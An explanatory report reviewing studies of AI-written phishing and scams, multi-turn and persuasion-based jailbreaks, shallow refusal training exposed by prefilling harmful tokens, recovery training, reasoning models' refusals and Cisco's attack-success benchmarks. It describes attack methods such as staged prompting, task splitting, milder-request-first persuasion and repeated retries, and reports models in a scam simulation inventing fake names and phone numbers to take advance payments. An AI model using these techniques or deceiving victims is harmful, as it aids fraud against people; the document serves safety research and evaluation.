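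Choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised the click rate, though a criminal would choose them too. The volunteers also knew they were in a study and got several emails within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual and lowered the rate. A click is only the start of a fraud, and the volunteers never had the chance to give away a password, so it isn't known how many would have stopped at that point. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that recommends measuring leaked passwords and reports of suspicious emails as well as clicks.

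### Compared with what?

To measure how much a chatbot helps a scammer, a study needs to know what would have happened without it:

added clicks = click rate with the chatbot's email − click rate with the email the scammer would otherwise have sent

The chatbot-written emails fooled 11% of the volunteers, but Reuters didn't measure how many an ordinary scam email would have fooled. If the rate would have been the same, the chatbots only made the emails faster to write.

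In 2023, IBM's security team ran a similar comparison at a healthcare company. It sent employees one phishing email written by its specialists and one written by ChatGPT, each to over 800 people. According to Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good*, 14% clicked on the human email and 11% on ChatGPT's. More people reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious, but it took five minutes to produce, while the specialists typically take about 16 hours. Two other companies agreed to take part but withdrew after seeing the emails.

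The test is weak evidence for the narrow human win that IBM declared, because chance alone could produce a gap of about three percentage points between groups of this size. The test also compared only two emails. The specialists had researched the company and mentioned a real staff programme, while ChatGPT's email was about careers in general. ChatGPT might have done as well with more information about the company.

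A later experiment suggests that it could. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups and used emails tailored to each recipient.

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam emails (control group) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

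By the formula above, AI added nothing for an expert and 42 percentage points for someone who would otherwise have sent ordinary scam emails. The experts did as well as the AI, so the gain probably comes from tailoring the emails, whether a person or an AI does it. AI reduces the work involved, since the study's automated tool also researched the targets and produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases. But with about 25 people per group, a result of 54% could reflect a true rate from about 35% to 70%, so a sizeable difference between AI and experts is still possible.

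Longer conversations may favour AI more. In a trial described in WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), 22 people chatted for a week without knowing they were test victims. Nearly half then did what a chatbot asked, such as downloading an app, while fewer than one in five did so for a human. The group was tiny, but the trial was right to compare chatbots with humans.

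### Tests since the Reuters investigation

Nobody appears to have repeated the Reuters test on the chatbots of late 2026, but two studies from that year ran tests similar to parts of it.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 2026). It divided each crime into 12 requests, with one version stating the criminal purpose and another giving a harmless-sounding one. The harmless-sounding versions got more help. Overall, 88.5% of answers were refusals or generic information, and only 5.6% contained something ready to use. Among models retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers contained something ready to use.

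Mai and colleagues counted useful answers to fixed requests, while the Reuters reporters could keep trying until they got an email. This may partly explain why the results from Mai and colleagues look far more reassuring.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study for the security company F-Secure, tested ten newer models in November. Each model played a seller who offers free furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance, a common scam in which the furniture never comes. The instructions didn't describe this as a scam and contained no jailbreak. The same model also played the buyer, at one of four levels of caution. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

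Grok, which was so compliant in 2025, refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 took the money in 25 conversations and agreed in 88 that the buyer could pay on delivery. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro took the money in 90, but with the most cautious buyer it agreed to payment on delivery in 29 of 30 conversations. Counting refusals would not have shown this, so Squire recommends scoring what happens to the victim's money.

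Whether the models should have refused at all is debatable. Honest sellers charge for delivery too, and nothing in the instructions said that the furniture didn't exist. In 133 conversations, a model's reasoning or messages treated the deal as a possible scam and the buyer still paid. One model reasoned that it intended to deliver, which a chatbot can't do. Some models also invented a name or phone number when the buyer asked who was selling. An honest seller doesn't need a fake phone number, so at that point the text itself revealed the fraud, at least to anyone who knew the number was made up.

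The buyers were language models that had been told they were in a simulation, so the 61% can't be read as a rate for real people. Like the Reuters figure, it also lacks a human comparison, because no human seller tried the same pitch on the same buyers.

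## Two experiments on how earlier text affects later answers

In the phishing tests, a chatbot could refuse a request and grant it a message or two later. Some of this is chance, but the messages in between may also change what the model is likely to write next. One experiment tested this effect on a chatbot's behaviour. Another measured the probabilities that models compute for each word, and its results suggest why a refusal can be overcome so easily.

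### A milder insult first

People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. The team worked mainly at the University of Pennsylvania and included Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his research on persuasion.

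In the harmless part of the study, the user asked the model to call them a jerk. The model complied in 18.8% of 1,000 control conversations, which contained only this request. In another 1,000 conversations, the user first asked for a milder insult, "bozo", and the model then complied with the "jerk" request every time.

The whole study tested seven methods of persuasion in 28,000 conversations, half of them about the insult. The researchers used only 28 scripts and ran each one 1,000 times. The result for any one script is therefore precise (chance could shift the 18.8% by about 2.4 points either way), but it doesn't show how a differently worded script would do. Wording clearly matters a lot, because compliance ranged from 2.1% to 90.4% across the seven control scripts for the insult, each of which left out the persuasion method it was compared with. However, when the team repeated the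 study with three more insults and some other requests, starting with a milder request raised compliance more reliably than any other method.

The answers were easier to judge than is usual in this field, because the judge only had to decide whether each one contained the insult. GPT-4o mini did the judging itself, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The control condition contained one message while the other condition contained two, so any friendly exchange beforehand might have worked as well as the milder insult. Another script in the study suggests that an earlier exchange isn't enough by itself. The user first told the model that it had unlimited time to help with a task, the model promised to help, and the user then asked for the insult in the same words. Only 13.2% of those conversations produced the insult, compared with 85.1% when the user instead gave the model 60 seconds.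 The content of an earlier turn can therefore make a very large difference, even when the user doesn't build up from a milder request.

It is still unclear whether the user's milder request or the model's own reply, "You're a bozo!", made the model more likely to give the harsher insult. An experiment to separate the two would have to include conversations in which the model refused to give the milder insult.

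Meincke and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the habit from human writing, in which people often act consistently with what they have already said. A plainer explanation is that a model continues text, and when a request for an insult has been followed by an insult, the obvious continuation of a second request is another insult. Both explanations predict the same result here.

The refusal in this test was also easy to overcome. An insult does little harm to someone who asks for it, and many people would call the original refusal a false refusal. A model may be less likely to give in when the request is more harmful.

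The researchers also ran a pilot with the larger GPT-4o. The persuasion methods raised compliance from 23% to 33% across all requests, excluding cases in which the model always or never complied. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in 126,000 conversations. They replaced the insult with more serious requests, so the study doesn't show whether the newer models would still say "jerk" after first saying "bozo". Across the seven methods, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Making a milder request first had one of the largest effects, raising compliance from 47% to 83%.

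### Where refusal training changes a model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied how refusal training affects a model's predictions. They compared two open-weight chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models, which had learned to continue text but hadn't yet been through refusal training.

The Llama chat model began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The researchers then made the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. A base model can already complete a refusal once it is started, so refusal training could succeed in ordinary tests by changing only the first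 few words of an answer.

To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured how much the chat model and the base model disagree at each position in an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the chat model gives each possible next word w the probability P(w), and the base model gives it Q(w), the divergence is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

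The sum is over every possible next word, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities match exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose someone has made a harmful request, and the answer can begin with only two words, "Sorry" or "Sure". The chat model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model 20% and 80%. Then

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15

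Now suppose the answer did begin with "Sure" and has gone on for twenty words. The next word can be only "then" or "next". The chat model gives them 55% and 45%, and the base model 50% each, so

D = 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5) = 0.052 − 0.047 ≈ 0.005

The second divergence is more than 200 times smaller than the first. By the twentieth word, the chat model is continuing the harmful answer almost exactly as the base model would. (The order of the two models matters. Swapping them in the first calculation gives 1.36 instead of 1.15.)

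The researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They gave these answers to the chat model and the base model and calculated the divergence between the two at every token. In both families, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

A model like this can pass a safety test easily, because the probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

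P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, continues with probability 0.9. The probability of both is 0.45. If training cuts only the first number, to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0009. The model looks 500 times safer, but only because it rarely starts a harmful answer. When researchers wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let the Llama chat model continue, it produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases. When they wrote the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

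Qi and colleagues think the training examples are part of the cause. People who write example refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. Training by reward doesn't make up for the lack of such examples, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. In the simplest kind of training, if the model gives the correct next word a probability of p, the push on that word's score is 1 − p. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, and a later word 95% once the refusal is under way. The push is 0.98 for the first word and 0.05 for the later one, so the start of the refusal gets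 nearly all the training.

Lyu and colleagues prove a general form of this for two common training methods, assuming that the model gives the later words a probability close to 100%. When they measured two Llama base models, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at roughly 50%. The proof therefore describes an extreme case, though the measurements show the same trend.

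### Training a model to turn back

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose supplying the missing examples. Each one contains a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer that breaks off into a refusal. They wrote 256 of these safety recovery examples and trained the Llama chat model a little further on them. The refusal came at the very start half of the time, as usual, and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it from becoming less useful.

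| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Harmful continuation before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against other kinds of attack. The success rate of one attack, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to a request, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The model became only slightly less useful. On a standard test, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%, although such a test could miss an increase in false refusals. Someone able to retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

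These results are impressive for 256 examples, but the test was close to the training. The model was trained to recover after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and tested with at most 40. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave 500 tokens of a harmful answer to a Gemma model that had received the same kind of recovery training. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused in at most 1.3%. Recovery training therefore still helps well beyond the range it covered, but much less than the table suggests.

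The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases, so a model that switched to harmless text without refusing would count as a failure. Still, Claude Sonnet 4, the commercial model in their study, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to restore the refusals without retraining. In the text that a chat model reads, a marker shows where each of its answers begins. Refusal training repeatedly pairs this marker with refusal, and when the researchers inserted it again in the middle of a harmful answer, most of the models refused to continue. With the marker inserted, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. A second version inserts the marker and runs a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that point. It caught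 nearly all the harmful answers in the open-weight models, up to 2,500 tokens in, and rarely stopped harmless ones.

The model's internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer, but during ordinary writing the model didn't act on them. This changes how the first-token finding should be understood, because the weakness seems to lie more in when the model checks itself than in what it can recognise.

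Other researchers have tried to make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of a model's training examples. Compared with a standard method, this made the model's total bias against harmful text about three times as large on the study's logarithmic scale, and the gain held between the 20th and 100th tokens. Lyu and colleagues propose training models to break off a harmful answer wherever it starts, including after a refusal has begun.

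### From one answer to a whole conversation

Refusal training covers only the first few tokens of each answer, but every new message makes the model start a new answer. Even at the tenth turn, the model starts from the marker where refusals are strongest, so this limited coverage doesn't explain why long conversations are risky. Users of an ordinary chat window also can't write the beginning of the chatbot's answer, although some services for programmers have allowed it.

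The finding helps explain why a small influence from earlier text can be enough to prevent a refusal. If a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, the conversation only has to make a different opening more likely. In the insult test, the model had just written an answer beginning "You're a", and it could begin the next one the same way. If it did, by the arithmetic above, it would be unlikely to refuse partway through.

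This connection is plausible, but neither study tested it. Meincke and colleagues counted insults without looking at word probabilities, and Qi and colleagues worked with single requests. Someone could test it fairly easily by running the insult conversations on an open-weight model and measuring how much the milder insult changes the probability of each possible opening.

The finding applies more directly to a single long answer that begins harmlessly and turns harmful partway through. The model has no reason to refuse at the start, which is the part of an answer that refusal training changes most. An output classifier could still catch the harmful part.

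The weakening of safeguards that OpenAI has acknowledged in long conversations may have another cause. In *Sugar-Coated Poison*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report that a small open-weight model's attention to its instructions fell as it wrote more harmless text, though they measured this on a single input.

Some of the success of multi-turn attacks may have little to do with these effects. *MT-JailBench* points out that an attacker who can send several messages also decides how to use each reply, when to retry and when to change direction. Someone who learns from three refusals may simply write a better fourth request, which might have worked just as well as the first message of a new chat. Studies of staged prompting could control for this by sending the final request again without the conversation before it. If it succeeds equally often, the attacker learned from the earlier turns,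 but those turns didn't affect the model.

Neither experiment explains splitting a task across separate conversations, where earlier answers can't influence later ones. The order of the questions doesn't have to matter there. Tom could have asked about the bread rolls before the calendar and still found out about his party.

Recovery training can't be expected to help with task splitting, because none of the answers begins with harmful text for the model to turn back from. The same is true within a single conversation if each part of the task is harmless on its own.

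Protecting against one form of staged prompting can also weaken protection against the other. If earlier answers make a model more compliant, it might be safer to judge each new request without them. In the insult test, that would bring compliance back down to about 19%. But with a split task, the earlier messages are the only evidence that anything is wrong. One solution is to have a separate classifier read the history, because it can use the earlier answers as evidence without having to write the next one.

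*ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence for multi-turn conversations, trains the model to write an assessment of the request, commit to a decision, and then reply. The trained and untrained versions diverge throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision, rather than mainly in the first few tokens. When the researchers overwrote the decision, they could make the reply either safer or less safe, so its safety still depends heavily on the decision. The training also made the reply itself somewhat harder to turn harmful.

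### Models that reason before answering

Many newer chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. This should make the first words of the answer matter less, because the model can consider the request before it starts to comply or refuse.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models and found that whether a model refused or answered a request rarely changed after the first fifth of its reasoning. They also trained a simple predictor on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model would go on to refuse and one that it would answer, the predictor told them apart 84% to 95% of the time. The reasoning often seemed to weigh both sides, but about 74% of its apparent changes of direction came when the outcome was already practically fixed.

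An early decision can be a good one, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. So Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. At least 70% of requests got the same result either way, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the four models tended to comply more with both kinds, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both.

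Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, attribute more influence to the reasoning. They had four open-weight models reason about each of 1,946 requests five times, then generate five answers from each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning agreed with one another much more than answers that followed different reasoning about the same request. The models therefore had not fully settled their answers before they began reasoning.

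The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ri and colleagues report averages over large sets of requests, many of them presumably clear-cut. To study where the decision forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. A patient attacker is likely to end up making such borderline requests, so the averages may understate how much reasoning matters to safety.

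For those borderline requests, Yamaguchi and colleagues found a problem similar to the first-token problem. In a small model trained to imitate a larger one, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and two sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results nearly every time. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually. Reasoning may therefore make the decision more gradual, but only if developers train the model to use it that way.

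A strong internal signal for refusal early in a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will refuse, either. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes several partly safety-trained models whose refusal signal stayed strong during the reasoning but dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

The persuasion experiments are the most direct evidence on earlier turns. All three newer models in the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues had reasoning switched on, and making a milder request first still worked on them. Their reasoning text sometimes described the persuasion, for example as an attempt to flatter the model. The overall effect was smaller than in the study of GPT-4o mini, but the requests had also changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reasoning. Cisco's test of 15 commercial models also provides evidence on how much reasoning mode helps.

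In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of recovery examples to reasoning models. They first showed that these models tend to follow whatever reasoning they are given. When four models had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, the average share of safe answers fell from about 58% to 37%. Starting from a safer model's reasoning raised the share.

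In training, the researchers therefore started the model's answers to some harmful requests with unsafe reasoning, and its answers to some harmless requests with overcautious reasoning. The model earned a high reward only if it overcame the bad start and gave a suitable answer. This worked best when about half of the answers started this way. When every answer to a harmful request started with unsafe reasoning, the model got less practice at starting well by itself and became less safe than when about half did.

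The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after ordinary reward training and after the new method. Higher is better in every row.

| Test by Peng and colleagues | Ordinary training | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers after unsafe reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to one set of jailbreak requests | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless but suspicious-looking requests | 78.0% | 91.9% |
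| Correct answers to a set of 500 maths problems | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The second row matters most for commercial chatbots, whose users usually can't write the model's reasoning for it. In that test, nobody inserted reasoning, yet the model still became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Peng and colleagues also inserted the unsafe reasoning up to three times in a row, telling the model each time to start over. Safe answers fell only from 98.7% to 97.4%, whereas after ordinary training they fell from 79.2% to 69.7%.

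## Cisco's test of 15 commercial models with one message and with many

The insult experiment and the work on first words suggest why earlier messages might weaken a refusal, but they don't measure how often a persistent attacker gets past commercial models. Cisco, which makes networking equipment and security software, has tried to measure this. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, both with single messages and in conversations. Conversations often worked much better, but Amazon's models were easier to attack with single messages, which makes the results hard to explain simply.

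### How Cisco ran the test

In the single-turn test, Cisco sent each model the same 2,006 prompts (30,090 in all), with no follow-up. Many were known to be good at getting past safeguards, so the results don't show how often a typical harmful request succeeds.

The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. The attacker used five strategies, including both forms of staged prompting, and could adapt each message to the model's last answer.

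It is hard to tell what counts as one attack. Conley and Chang define an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt over several turns, but they also count about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The totals work out at roughly 97 conversations per model. Cisco's previous study used 96 harmful aims with five strategies for each, so a "conversation" here may be a group of exchanges with the same aim. Alternatively, the attacker may have made several attempts within one exchange. The number of chances the attacker had per attack depends on which reading is correct.

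The report also doesn't name the judge. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they don't explain how much of the labelling was automatic. Any labelling errors matter most for the safest models. If a model really failed 1% of the time and the judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of its safe answers, the reported rate would be about 2.5%, and more than half of that would be the judge's mistakes.

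Conley and Chang do give margins of error, using the standard formula

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

where p is the success rate and N the number of attempts. The largest margin in the single-turn test is 2.11 percentage points, for Amazon's Nova Lite. In the multi-turn test each model faced about 466 attacks, so the formula gives about 3.9 points either way for GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68%.

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, but attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, each model would have only about 97 independent results, and the margin for GPT-5.4 would be 8.6 points. The biggest differences between models would still be clear, but the ranking of the eight models with the lowest multi-turn rates, between 7.89% and 16.20%, would be mostly uncertain.

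### Results for single messages and conversations

| Model | One message | Several messages | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
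| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 differed by about half a percentage point on single messages, a gap that chance could easily produce, but in conversations GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude. The contrast was greater between Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning. Single messages got past each of them about 34% of the time, but attacks made over a conversation succeeded 8% of the time against Nova 2 Lite and 88% of the time against Grok.

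Success rates depended far more on the model than on the strategy. The five strategies had average success rates between 20.04% and 29.89% across all the models. Within every strategy, the gap between the most and the least resistant model was at least 79 percentage points.

The smaller versions of GPT-5.4, called Mini and Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half the full model's rate. OpenAI may have made them safer, but they may also just be less capable. An attack succeeds only if the model delivers what the attacker wanted, and a weaker model may lose track of the conversation or write something useless.

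### The earlier test of open-weight models

Six months earlier, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) had run a similar test on eight open-weight models for *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and held 499 conversations, which averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages and judged the results. The attacks' average success rate was 13.11% with one message and 64.21% with several, and all eight models had a higher rate with several.

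Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their table gives a range of about 1.7 times (Google's Gemma 3 1B) to 8.5 times (Microsoft's Phi-4), which is still large.

The two forms of staged prompting succeeded about equally often in the study. Averaged over the eight models, gradual escalation worked 63.7% of the time and dividing the request into parts worked 65.4%. But the attacker sent all the parts in one conversation, where the model could see them together, so we can't apply the result to someone who opens a new chat for each part.

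Gemma had the lowest multi-turn rate, 25.86%, although single-message attacks worked on it slightly more often than average. Chang and colleagues attribute the low rate to Google's attention to safety. Gemma was also by far the smallest model tested, at about one billion parameters, and a model that small may struggle to follow an attacker's plan for ten turns. Chang and colleagues suggest comparing models of different sizes from the same family, and the GPT-5.4 results are a first hint that size matters.

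In Cisco's 2026 study, all three Amazon models showed the opposite of the pattern Cisco had found in open models. Cisco therefore overstated its findings when it wrote, in a blog post on the study, that the pattern also holds in closed models.

### Reasoning mode on Grok

Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and then on, using the same prompts and test system. With reasoning on, the single-turn rate fell from 34.15% to 23.98%, and the multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. This is the best-controlled comparison in the report because little else changed.

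This effect is much bigger than the one Ri and colleagues found in open-weight models, but their tests used single requests. Reasoning before answering might help more in a long conversation, where the model can detect where the conversation is heading. This is only a guess based on one model.

Cisco didn't measure false refusals, so part of the improvement could come from Grok refusing more of everything, as one of the models tested by Ri and colleagues did. A company deciding whether to pay for reasoning would want to know both how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Conley and Chang reasonably ask providers to publish how such settings affect safety, since a customer who switches reasoning off to save money may not know that this makes the model much easier to attack.

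### Limits of Cisco's figures

Cisco tested the models as programmers can rent them, without the instructions, filters and account checks that a finished product adds, so the 24.68% for GPT-5.4 is not a user's chance of getting past ChatGPT's safeguards. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who describe Cisco's public leaderboard of model security, write that some cloud providers apply filters that a tester can't switch off. Some models may therefore have been protected by filters that others lacked.

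Another limit is that Cisco used different prompts in the two settings. In the single-turn test, the content that got through most often was hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). In the multi-turn test, the categories that often got through included murder (61.33%), "branded content" (48.00%) and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions (41.33%). A model that readily produces profanity but refuses requests about violence would do worse in the single-turn test for reasons unrelated to the number of messages. This might be why Amazon's models seem to do better in the multi-turn test.

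Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of mistake to a medical trial that sets three-year survival under an old treatment against two-year survival under a new one. Both figures may be accurate, but the difference between them doesn't measure the new treatment's effect. Likewise, readers can use each of Cisco's columns to rank the models within one setting, but the difference between the columns mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of different requests.

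The rates also give every success equal weight, so a rude word counts as much as help with a murder. Each of the multi-turn categories just mentioned contains only 75 attacks, five per model, and Conley and Chang warn against drawing conclusions about individual models from them.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. It concluded from the study that protection has to come from guardrails and monitoring outside the model, and it sells both in a product called AI Defense. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, announced in November that the product would also use a model from Anthropic, one of the companies Cisco ranks, to attack customers' systems in search of weaknesses. Nothing suggests that Cisco's commercial interests affected the figures, and it did publish the Amazon results, which complicate its message. Still,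 an independent group should repeat the test.

Cisco's leaderboard averages each model's resistance to single messages and to multi-turn attacks, and labels scores of 85% or more "Excellent". On the May figures, GPT-5.4 resisted 97.26% of single messages and 75.32% of multi-turn attacks. Its average of 86.3% would therefore count as excellent, even though it failed in about a quarter of multi-turn attacks. Cisco would do better to rank the two results separately, since it has itself argued that a single number can mislead buyers.

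### Does staging or repetition do the work?

Cisco's conversations might work better simply because they gave the attacker more chances, even if the earlier messages had no effect on the model. Suppose someone attacks GPT-5.4 ten times with single messages, and each attempt succeeds with the measured probability of 2.74%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0274)^10 ≈ 24%

This is almost exactly the multi-turn rate that Cisco reported, but it doesn't show that staging adds nothing. The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. The number ten is also arbitrary, because Cisco doesn't report how many real attempts each attack contained.

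Doing the same calculation for other models is a better check. The last column shows how many independent single messages, each succeeding at the single-turn rate s, would be needed to match the measured multi-turn rate m. The formula is ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − s).

| Model | Measured with several messages | Predicted from ten single messages | Single messages needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% | 24% | 10.2 |
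| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | 20% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% | 86% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 88.30% | 98% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.47% | 94% | 2.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% | 98% | 0.2 |

Repetition alone can't explain the result for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, where the attack success rate fell from 34.05% with one message to 7.89% with many. Extra chances can't make at least one success less likely, so the drop must have come from the different prompts, the judge or the conversation itself.

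The other rows don't fit one number of attempts either. All the models went through the same test, so if repetition with equal odds fully explained the results, the last column would be roughly the same for every model. Without reasoning, a conversation with Grok was as likely to succeed as about five single messages. If the same had been true with reasoning on, the multi-turn rate would have been about 76%, but it was 43.47%.

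The assumption of equal odds also makes the 24% estimate too high. Suppose one prompt in ten gets past GPT-5.4 with probability 27.4% and the other nine never do. The average is still 2.74%, but with ten tries at each, only about 9.6% of the prompts would succeed. Any unevenness lowers the result, so 24% is the upper limit for ten independent repeats of Cisco's prompts, and the true figure is probably well below it.

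Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method. They estimate how the chance of success varies from request to request, then predict the success rate after a large number N of tries:

success rate ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

C and α are numbers fitted to the results of a smaller test. A smaller α means that more requests rarely succeed and that the success rate rises more slowly with extra tries. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of tries leaves about 76% of the remaining requests unanswered. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within one or two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12 points.

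Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A test with one try and a test with fifteen could therefore differ on which attack is more dangerous, and each result would be correct for that number of tries.

Nguyen and colleagues sent a small model the same requests over and over and showed that repetition alone can work. They caution that the formula for independent tries may not describe an attacker who learns from each reply.

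There is also evidence that conversation itself helps harmful requests succeed. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single messages with conversations on the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each. Conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. Using the same aims avoids one weakness of Cisco's comparison, but the other remains, because each conversation still contains several messages, any of which might succeed by luck.

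An older study, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), found that the same content could get past safeguards in one message but fail when spread over several, or the reverse, so better protection in one setting didn't guarantee protection in the other. This makes the Amazon results less surprising but doesn't explain them.

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) replayed multi-turn attacks in new conversations, leaving out the earliest messages. On average, about the last half of the original messages was enough to get equally far. The attacker may have needed the earlier messages to work out what to ask, even if they had no effect on the model, which would be closer to repeated attempts than to making a request in stages. But the remaining half usually still had more than one message, so some context probably did matter.

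Both effects seem to be real, but apparently nobody has yet measured how large each one is in a commercial model. In 2025, Chang and colleagues proposed a useful control: sending the same single prompts three or five times and comparing the results. The 2026 report does not include this comparison.

### What changes when turns, retries and judges are fixed

*MT-JailBench* shows how much a multi-turn success rate depends on the test conditions, though it doesn't compare conversations with repeated single messages. The researchers ran five published attack methods on the same 159 harmful requests. They first gave each method roughly the conditions its inventors had used, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. Then they limited all five to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

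The researchers also compared each method's own way of judging success with a stricter rule under which three judges all had to agree. The table gives the results for GPT-5, with letters in place of the methods' names.

| Method | Original limits, own judge | Same limits, own judge | Original limits, three judges | Same limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
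| B | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
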